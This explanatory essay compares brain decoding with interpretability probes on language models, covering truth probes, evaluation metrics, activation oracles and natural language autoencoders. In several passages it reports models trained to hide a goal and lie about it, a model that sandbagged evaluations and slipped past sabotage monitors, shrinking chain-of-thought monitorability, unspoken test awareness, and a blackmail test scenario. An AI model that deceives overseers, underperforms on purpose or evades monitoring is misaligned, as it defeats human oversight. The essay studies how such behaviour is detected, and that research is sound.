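# Whether Internal States Can Reveal What a Mind or an AI Model Knows or Intends

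## Knowledge, intention and the states that are recorded

Neuroscientists and AI researchers both try to work out what a person or an AI model believes, knows or intends from recordings of internal activity. In people, the recordings come from brain scanners and electrodes. In a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they are the numbers the program computes while answering a question. Neuroscientists usually call this work neural decoding, and AI researchers consider it part of interpretability. Both fields make much the same inference, from a physical or computational state to a state of mind.

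In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) questioned two language models about the same hidden goal, and both models denied having it. One denial was true, but the other was a lie, because earlier training had given that model the goal and taught it to deny having it. A reader could not have identified the lie from the two answers alone, but a decoder working from the models' internal numbers could mostly distinguish them. Both models were what AI researchers call model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait so that detection methods can be scored against a right answer.

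### Belief, knowledge and intention

Calling one of those denials a lie presupposes that the model believed it had the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. One of its examples is the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. A woman who put her mug there an hour ago still believes it is there while she thinks about lunch.

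Now suppose that a colleague has taken the mug away. Her belief that it is on the desk is now false, so she no longer knows where it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists find it overwhelmingly plausible that "what is false cannot be known". Nothing in her head has changed, so even a complete recording of her brain would not be enough to show that she knows where the mug is, and someone would also have to check the desk.

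Even a true belief can fall short of knowledge. A stranger who has never seen the office might guess that there is a mug on the desk, feel sure of it and be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* explains that knowledge traditionally also requires good support for the belief, such as evidence or reasoning, without which a true belief "may as well be a lucky guess". Philosophers have since found counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and disagree about how to repair it, but most still think knowledge requires more than a belief that happens to be true.

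An intention is a commitment to do something. The woman intends to wash her mug after lunch, so she has settled on doing it and, other things being equal, will arrange her afternoon to make it happen. She may also wish the mug were already clean, feel an urge to leave it in the sink, and predict from experience that she will forget, but none of these is an intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs from desires by what makes each succeed. A belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. Intentions are like desires in this respect, but they also involve commitment. (Philosophers also call beliefs and desires "intentional states", meaning only that they are about something.) These distinctions matter for decoding because a signal that predicts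 what someone will do next might come from an urge or a habit rather than an intention.

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is something that could be found inside a head. Most accept some version of representationalism, on which a person who believes something has a stored representation of it that plays the right role in thought and action. Dispositionalists hold that belief depends instead on a person's pattern of actual and potential behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines even if we have no idea what his insides are like. For a dispositionalist, an internal recording can at most be evidence about belief, in the way that an X-ray is evidence about whether someone can walk. A recording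 would be most useful when behaviour does not show what a person believes, as with someone recently paralysed, or a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and tells no one, but these cases are also difficult for the traditional form of dispositionalism to explain.

### What the recordings contain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, oxygenated blood flows in, and the scanner detects the change in oxygen. This response peaks around five seconds after the activity that caused it. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often two or three millimetres on a side, and produces an image of the whole brain every second or two. Each voxel's value is an average over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, which may be doing different things. The person has to lie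 still inside a large magnet, and head movement can ruin the data.

Electroencephalography (EEG) has roughly the opposite strengths. Electrodes on the scalp, typically a few dozen to a couple of hundred, register voltage changes from millisecond to millisecond. But the skull and scalp blur the signal, so each electrode mixes activity from centimetres of cortex, and structures deep in the brain contribute little. Blinks and jaw movements also produce larger voltages at the scalp than brain activity does. The equipment is cheap, though, and a nurse can wheel it to a bedside.

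Electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain avoid much of the blurring, and the finest pick up the firing of individual neurons. But a good recording covers only several hundred neurons, out of about 86 billion in a human brain. Surgeons implant electrodes only for medical reasons, such as finding where a patient's epileptic seizures start, or in clinical trials, so the tissue researchers can study depends on the patient's illness.

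The states recorded from a language model are called activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains how a model produces them, using the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network transforms the result. The model uses the last token's list in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text.

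These lists run to thousands of numbers. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers in each list would produce 300,000 numbers for every token and 300 million for a conversation of a thousand tokens. All of them can be saved exactly, without the skull or the five-second lag that limit brain scans. But as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, lists of raw numbers are opaque to a human reader. In practice, researchers use only part of what they could save. The decoders that Hollinsworth and colleagues built take activations from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, and only from the last exchange of the conversation.

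### From a recording to a belief

Getting from any of these recordings to a claim about what someone believes or intends takes four steps:

1. Record an internal state.
2. Decode information from it, usually with a statistical procedure that has learned from examples with known answers.
3. Show that the person or model uses that information.
4. Attribute a belief, some knowledge or an intention.

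Suppose the model with a hidden goal lies about it. Researchers save its activations as it writes the denial, and a decoder classifies the denial as false. This shows that the activations differ in some way between this denial and honest ones, but not what the difference is. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a toy example in which activations for true and false sentences form two separate clouds of dots. The gap between the clouds might reflect truth, or some other property that differs between the two sets of sentences.

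Even if the difference does concern truth, the model might not use it. A thermometer on the outside wall of a house carries information about the weather, but it doesn't affect the heating unless somebody has connected the two. Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the relevant activation and seeing whether the answer changes.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use by the model in producing its output. They treat all four as matters of degree. Some critics argue that a language model cannot really know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet humans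 track the truth in some domains, some of the time. The reply seems right, but it shows only that language models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say themselves that models may turn out to have nothing that meets their requirements.

Anyone who wants to test a belief decoder also needs some independent way of saying what the model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues are frank that this is difficult in general. They accept any of three grounds:

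- The text in front of the model contains clear evidence for a claim, such as the output of a tool it has just used.
- The model affirms the claim in a neutral setting and contradicts it only under some pressure or incentive. In one of their tests the neutral setting meant posing a multiple-choice question ten times and keeping it only if the model chose the same letter every time.
- The model did well in training of a kind where doing well required taking the claim to be true.

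None of these requires examining the model's internal states, so they can be used to check a decoder that relies on those states. The appeal to training seems the weakest of them, since a model might learn to behave in a certain way without learning that it does so.

### Access to brains and to models

Economists and decision theorists infer people's beliefs from their choices between bets. If someone can have either a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it snows, their choice shows which they think is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this method fails with a language model, which cannot receive the dollar and might not value it. They add that models have architectures unlike the human brain and share no evolutionary or cultural history with us, so we lack much of what we take for granted when interpreting one another.

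In 2024 they could also argue that there was little behaviour to judge models by, because models only produced text and did not plan far ahead. That is less true now that AI models work as agents on long tasks with many steps. Their conduct over hours of work is roughly the kind of evidence we use for people. This makes looking inside less necessary than it was, but behaviour still does not help when a model has reason to act in a way that does not match what it believes.

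Researchers have more access to a model than any neuroscientist has to a brain. They can inspect every activation and every weight (the numbers, fixed after training, that determine how the model computes), and they can change a single activation and see how the output changes. A model also starts each new conversation in the same state, unless someone has given it a memory, so researchers can repeat an experiment with one thing changed. They can't do this with a person, who can't return to the state they were in before they heard a question. Doctors can stimulate brain tissue with magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes, but these affect great numbers of cells at once. Full access to a model requires its weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep to themselves for their leading models, so outside researchers mostly study models whose weights anyone can download.

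Neuroscientists study a familiar kind of subject. We already know that people have beliefs and intentions, that they recognise faces and forget appointments, and roughly how a healthy adult behaves when trying to hide something. Volunteers can also describe what they were thinking during a scan, and although these reports are fallible, they come from people with the same kind of brain as the researcher. A language model's self-reports are weaker evidence, because the model was trained on human writing and would probably produce descriptions of beliefs and feelings whether or not it had any.

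A model may not have a single set of beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to behave differently depending on whether its instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer or a free-tier user. It steered enterprise customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. They suggest that we might describe the free-tier character as believing that it has no hidden goal. A character with its own apparent beliefs and aims in a given context is called a persona. One set of weights may support several personas, which has no close parallel in a healthy human.

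### Why people want such readings

Investigators would like to know whether a suspect recognises a crime scene or is lying about an alibi, but behaviour is a poor guide because the suspect controls it. Behaviour is also a poor guide for doctors whose patients can neither move nor speak after a brain injury, since some of these patients may be aware of everything around them.

AI companies want to audit their models before release and understand failures afterwards. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result means less if the model knew it was being tested. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in the model's activations where, as they describe it, Claude believed it was being evaluated and did not say so.

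Until recently, the easier place to look was the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out in ordinary language before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gave an architectural reason to expect this text to be informative. Within a model, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layers can reach the first ones again only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. Reasoning with more consecutive steps than the layers can accommodate therefore has to pass through the written text, which acts as the model's working memory. The argument implies a limit on how much reasoning can go unwritten, but that limit is higher for models that can do more within their layers.

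AI models appear to be getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI attributes the change to greater control over written reasoning on simpler tasks and to an ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On December 2, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that the institute's own pre-release tests suggested the same trend. A day later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026)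 described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It gave this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on methods that are immediately useful for safety.

Lindsey's team builds tools for reading activations and has an obvious interest in concluding that such tools are needed, but OpenAI and the AI Security Institute have less of one. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall, and apparently still unable to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require, though denying a hidden goal is not a complex task. The models' written reasoning did reveal the lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected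 for their hidden-goal tests, and the researchers had to delete that reasoning to make the lying and honest transcripts look alike. They would not need to do so for a model that can lie without first writing about it.

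## How a decoder is trained and tested

To train a decoder, researchers need a question with a fixed set of answers and many recorded states for which they already know the correct answer. They fit a classifier to most of these examples and test it on the rest.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations show that its answer to a trivia question is correct. They gave three small language models 20,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and sampled 32 answers to each question. They counted an answer as correct if its text roughly matched the reference answer. They then ran each question and answer through the model, saved the activations and trained classifiers on them. They kept 2,000 more questions for tuning and another 2,000 for the final test.

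A decoder learns to predict whatever the labels record. Here they record whether an answer is correct, not whether the model takes it to be correct. Labels can also be inaccurate. When Bhandari and colleagues tested their decoders on PopQA, a dataset about obscure people and things, the models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the matching rule marked each request as a wrong answer. A decoder scored against those labels gets credit for detecting those requests.

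### Linear probes

The most common probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that a statement is true. Logistic regression fits the probe by adjusting w and b so that p is high for the true examples and low for the false ones. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks, and researchers later used them to look for truth in language models.

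A difference-of-means probe is simpler still. Its w is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The threshold can go halfway between the two averages.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two true statements give (3,1) and (2,2), and two false ones give (1,1) and (0,2). The averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so w = (2,0), and a statement's score is twice its first number. The true statements score 6 and 4, and the false ones 2 and 0. The point halfway between the averages scores 3, so the threshold is 3. Setting b = −3 in the formula gives the four statements probabilities of 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05.

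The probe classifies all four statements correctly, but four statements aren't enough to establish what the first number measures. Suppose it measures familiarity, and the two true statements were well known. An obscure true statement might then produce the activation (1,1), score 2 and be labelled false. A more complex classifier would not help, because one of the false training statements also has the activation (1,1). The researchers would need to include obscure truths and familiar falsehoods in their examples, and the activation would need a third number that differed between the two. Real truth probes have failed in a comparable way on sentences containing "not".

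Even without a confusion of this kind, two probes can agree on every training example and disagree afterwards. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts the difference of means for how the activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false)

The μs are the two averages, and the matrix Σ describes how the numbers vary together among statements with the same label. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. In the example, the two numbers always add up to 4 for a true statement and 2 for a false one. LDA, with the small correction needed for a sample this tiny, would therefore classify statements by that sum. It would label a new statement at (1,3) true, while difference of means would label it false.

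### Pattern analysis of brain scans

Neuroscientists use the same formula, with voxels in place of the numbers in an activation. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a typical experiment in which volunteers look at striped patterns tilted one way or another. The researchers choose a brain region, such as part of the primary visual cortex, and treat each voxel in it as one dimension of a space. Each viewing of a pattern is a point in that space, and the researchers train a linear classifier to find a boundary between the points for one tilt and the points for the other.

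The usual classifier in fMRI is the support vector machine. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, explain that it differs from logistic regression only in how it counts errors during fitting. The support vector machine ignores examples that are already well on the correct side of the boundary. Both methods produce one weight per voxel, and researchers often plot these weights as a map of the brain.

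The practical difference between AI probes and brain decoders is the amount of data. Bhandari and colleagues fitted each of their probes to at least 643,000 examples, with two or three thousand numbers in each activation. A brain-imaging study typically has hundreds of observations and more voxels than observations, so many different sets of weights will fit the training data perfectly, mostly by fitting noise. The standard remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Researchers also reuse scarce data through cross-validation, splitting it repeatedly so that different parts serve as the test set. Varoquaux and colleagues recommend testing on 10% to 20% of the data each time. Even so, they found that confidence intervals of 10% are typical, wide enough to cast doubt on many published comparisons between decoders.

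### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a decoder scores six of a model's answers for how likely each is to be wrong, and flags any answer that scores above 0.5.

| Answer | In fact | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 | yes |
| B | right | 0.6 | yes |
| C | wrong | 0.4 | no |
| D | right | 0.3 | no |
| E | right | 0.2 | no |
| F | right | 0.1 | no |

The decoder classifies four of the six answers correctly, an accuracy of 67%. A decoder that never flagged anything would do equally well, because four of the six answers are right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on wrong answers (one of two, or 50%) and on right answers (three of four, or 75%). This decoder scores 62.5%, while one that never flagged anything would score 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of right answers that the decoder flags, here one in four.

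AUROC depends only on the ranking, whatever the threshold. There are eight ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. The exception is C, which scores below B. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch both wrong answers without adding a false alarm, so the ranking was better than the results at the original threshold suggested. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the ranking is mostly reversed. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found this in *Beyond Liars' Bench* when they trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on another.

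A decoder with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds people would want to use. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for physics questions on which a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts had an AUROC of 0.76, but it missed 71% of those questions at a threshold that allowed 10% false positives. Anyone who would act on a decoder's reading should ask for its miss rate at a given false positive rate.

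### Layers, positions and people

A probe reads from a chosen layer of the model. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to separate factual answers from hallucinations (fluent but made-up ones) in three models with seven or eight billion weights. The best layer was the 14th, 16th or 18th, depending on the model. The choice made only a modest difference, with an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 in the middle of the model and 0.918 at the end. It mattered much more when Moustafa and colleagues moved a logistic probe from a fifth of the way through a model to two-thirds. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on one set of lies and fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on another.

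Trying dozens of layers and reporting the best test score will make a decoder look better than it is, since some layer will do well by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training portion of each split.

How well a decoder works also depends on where in the text it reads the activations. Some researchers use the last token of an answer, and others average over all its tokens. Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and read the activation there. When they applied the same probes to the last token of the answer itself, the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.70 on Google's Gemma model but was no better than chance on the Llama and Qwen models.

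For brain recordings, the equivalent choices are the region and the moment. In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) showed 20 volunteers pictures of 48 objects, half of them animate, and recorded magnetic fields around the head every millisecond. They trained a separate decoder for each moment to see when the distinction between animate and inanimate objects appeared. As a check, they included the tenth of a second before each picture came up, because a decoder that succeeds then must be picking up something other than the picture.

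Brains also differ from one another far more than copies of a model do. Kilmarx, Oblak and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation*, used fMRI to decode which of four fingers a person was pressing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across 17 healthy people, decoders trained on the same person's scans were right 94.7% of the time. Decoders trained on other people's scans were right 46.0% of the time when the brains were aligned by anatomy, and 88.8% when they were aligned by function, which matches voxels with similar responses.

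But functional alignment needs recordings from the new person doing the same task, and it needed about 40 finger presses to work well. It is reasonable to ask this of a patient, but probably not of an unwilling suspect.

When data from many people are pooled, a decoder for a diagnosis may simply be recognising individuals if the same person appears in both the training and the test data. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes a network that correctly identified which of 40 people an EEG recording came from 62.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

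Different AI models need different probes as well. The activations of the three models that Bhandari and colleagues studied differ even in length. But every copy of a given model is identical, so a probe trained on one copy works on all of them.

### Checking what a good score means

The test data should differ from the training data in whatever ways the decoder is supposed to ignore. fMRI scans taken seconds apart resemble each other, so Varoquaux and colleagues recommend holding out whole sessions or whole people. Grootswagers and colleagues held out every recording of a given object, so their decoder had to tell whether objects absent from the training data were animate. For a language model, the equivalent is to hold out whole topics or test on a different dataset.

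Another check is to shuffle the labels, refit the decoder and see whether it still appears to work. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a question with three possible answers were right between 69% and 91% of the time, depending on the model. With shuffled labels they averaged 33%, about what guessing would give.

Repeating the shuffle many times gives a significance test. If k of N shuffled decoders do at least as well as the real one, then p = (k + 1)/(N + 1). *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports a decoder that scored 0.860 at telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. None of 100 shuffled decoders matched it, so p was 1/101, or about 0.01. The same method scored 0.670 at telling Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, but about one in ten shuffled decoders did as well.

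Shuffling shows only that the decoder depends on the labels. In the two-number example above, shuffling would break the labels' link with familiarity as completely as their link with truth, so the familiarity detector would pass the test.

Researchers can catch some of these cases with a baseline that uses the text but not the activations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 methods for detecting hallucinations on six test sets. On one widely used set, HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.98. Four of the six sets included the answer in the prompt. On the other two, where models wrote their answers freely, word overlap and most of the published methods performed at chance. Two probes trained on labelled activations still reached about 0.91 on one of these sets, but no method worked on the other.

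Probes sometimes clearly beat classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify what kind of capability a user's request calls for, using requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, and the text classifiers about 62%. A model's uncertainty about its next word is also an easy baseline to compute, but it is harder to beat. In *Confidence Without Cause*, this baseline scored 0.727 and the probe 0.760, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of 135.

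### Control tasks and the capacity of a probe

A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can draw a curved one and so pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. But an activation usually preserves most of the information in the text, so a powerful enough MLP could compute the answer itself, even if the model had not.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probes on labels assigned to each word at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them.

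The linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. The MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP, which was only 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech but much better at memorising random labels. Shrinking the MLP's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

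*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control score may not measure the probe alone, because a representation might also carry the information needed for the random task. That seems right, and selectivity is probably best treated as a warning sign. Researchers still use control tasks, now usually to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a problem directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might have learned only to tell early activations from late ones. To test for this, the control shuffled labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat it by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average.

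### Whether flexible probes transfer better

Findings from 2026 conflict on whether MLPs outperform linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues trained MLPs and three kinds of linear probe on TriviaQA and tested them on two other datasets without retraining. The MLP did best in five of six comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.74. In the sixth, with Qwen on PopQA, it scored 0.57 and a difference-of-means probe scored 0.67. Lee and colleagues found that an MLP came within 0.002 of regularised logistic regression in all nine of their model-dataset combinations. They suggest that complicated probes often look better only because researchers fit the simple ones badly, with too little data. Bhandari and colleagues checked this explanation by fitting LDA to their full training set, and most of the gap remained.

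Lee and colleagues used factual and hallucinated versions of answers written in advance. They showed that the length of the answers could not explain their results. The wording might, however, given what Hussain and Kantarcioglu found in datasets of this type. When Lee and colleagues tried their difference-of-means direction on answers a model had generated itself, the AUROC fell to 0.477.

Bhandari and colleagues used each model's own answers and did more to prevent shortcuts. They used probes to detect whether an added word, "True" or "False", correctly described the answer. They included equal numbers of all four combinations of correct or incorrect answer with "True" or "False", so an answer's length or style could not predict the label by itself.

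This design favours flexible probes, however. "Agree" covers correct answers marked "True" and wrong answers marked "False". On a plot with correctness on one axis and the added word on the other, these cases are opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already computed whether the word and the answer agree. An MLP probe can combine the two facts itself, but it could also combine the added word with the answer's length, which would reintroduce the shortcut. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. Their models were also small, with about three billion weights or fewer.

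In other studies, flexible probes helped little or not at all. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that an MLP added only 0.037 AUROC on average in medical question answering. On the style of writing least like the training data, the plain difference of means beat logistic regression by 0.070. Moustafa and colleagues tried a probe that also used products of pairs of numbers. It averaged 0.42 on unfamiliar kinds of lie, while logistic regression averaged 0.47, so neither transferred.

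The choice of training examples probably matters more than the shape of the boundary. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. It scored 0.606, while a linear probe trained on sandbagging itself scored 0.869. A linear probe could therefore read the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction from the role-play examples.

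## Turning internal states into sentences

A probe can detect only what researchers train it to detect. One trained to detect false statements will not show that a model has assumed, for no good reason, that its user is Russian. Anthropic discovered such a case with a newer kind of decoder that returns words instead of a score. Neuroscientists have also built decoders that produce text from brain recordings. Most of these decoders contain a language model, which can produce a plausible sentence whether or not the recording supports it.

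### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add a saved activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

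h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers, so the formula scales v to the size of h before adding it. The oracle then writes an answer as a chatbot would.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a passage, such as whether a statement was true. The rest asked the oracle to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations. This last kind needs no human labelling, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

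Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle, which had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a model that silently followed an encoded instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52% for the earlier method. The prompts did not contain the secret words, so the oracle could not have named them just by reconstructing the prompt. On Taboo it was still wrong about four times in five, and its wrong answers look like its right ones because it was not trained to express doubt.

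Like a flexible probe, an oracle may work out an answer that the model never did. In its summary of the work, Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles, like probes, learn from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic found a way to do without them in May 2026. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from copies of the target. A verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. A reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The two train together to reduce the average squared error:

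L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Researchers report the fraction of variance explained. They divide the NLA's error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

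This objective doesn't require the verbaliser to write readable English, let alone true English. When the two parts started as plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They acknowledge that starting with imitations of another model's guesses introduces unknown biases.

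The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in the original language. This seems to me the best of their case studies, because they could confirm the faulty data without relying on the descriptions.

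In another case, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked only about half the time. When it did, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

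### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude will blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. The NLA's description of an activation from that transcript included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

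Nobody can look up what Opus 4.6 really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed when that belief ought to change. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They then made three comparisons:

- **Tests against ordinary use.** The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 test sets. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
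- **Changing the activations.** The researchers computed the difference between the model's activations when a prompt stated that it was being tested and when a matched prompt did not. Adding this difference raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six test sets they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts in eleven test sets to resemble real requests. A chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the changes were within noise.

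The first and last of these comparisons may only show that the verbaliser itself recognises benchmark questions. One description that counted as awareness was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science test. The verbaliser is adapted from Opus 4.6 and can presumably recognise the format of such questions, which rewriting them would remove. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbaliser is less able to make such inferences because it receives a single activation and not the conversation, but one activation may be enough to identify a famous test. Changing the activations partly avoids this problem because the test questions stay the same. However, it shows only that the NLA can detect a representation of being tested when researchers put one there, not that the model already had one.

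Together, the results make unspoken awareness likely in at least some transcripts, but they do not show how common it is, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand usually did not include the relevant passage.

### The workspace lens

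In July, Anthropic published a simpler translator, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The J-lens builds on the logit lens, an older technique that takes an activation from the middle of a model and reads next-token predictions from it as if it came from the last layer. This gives a list of words, but the lists from earlier layers are often meaningless because those layers encode information differently.

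The J-lens corrects for the difference. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation would change the last layer's activations, both at the same position and at every later one. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the model's own table for converting last-layer activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that an activation like this one tends to make the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate the words the model is ready to use from those it is about to output.

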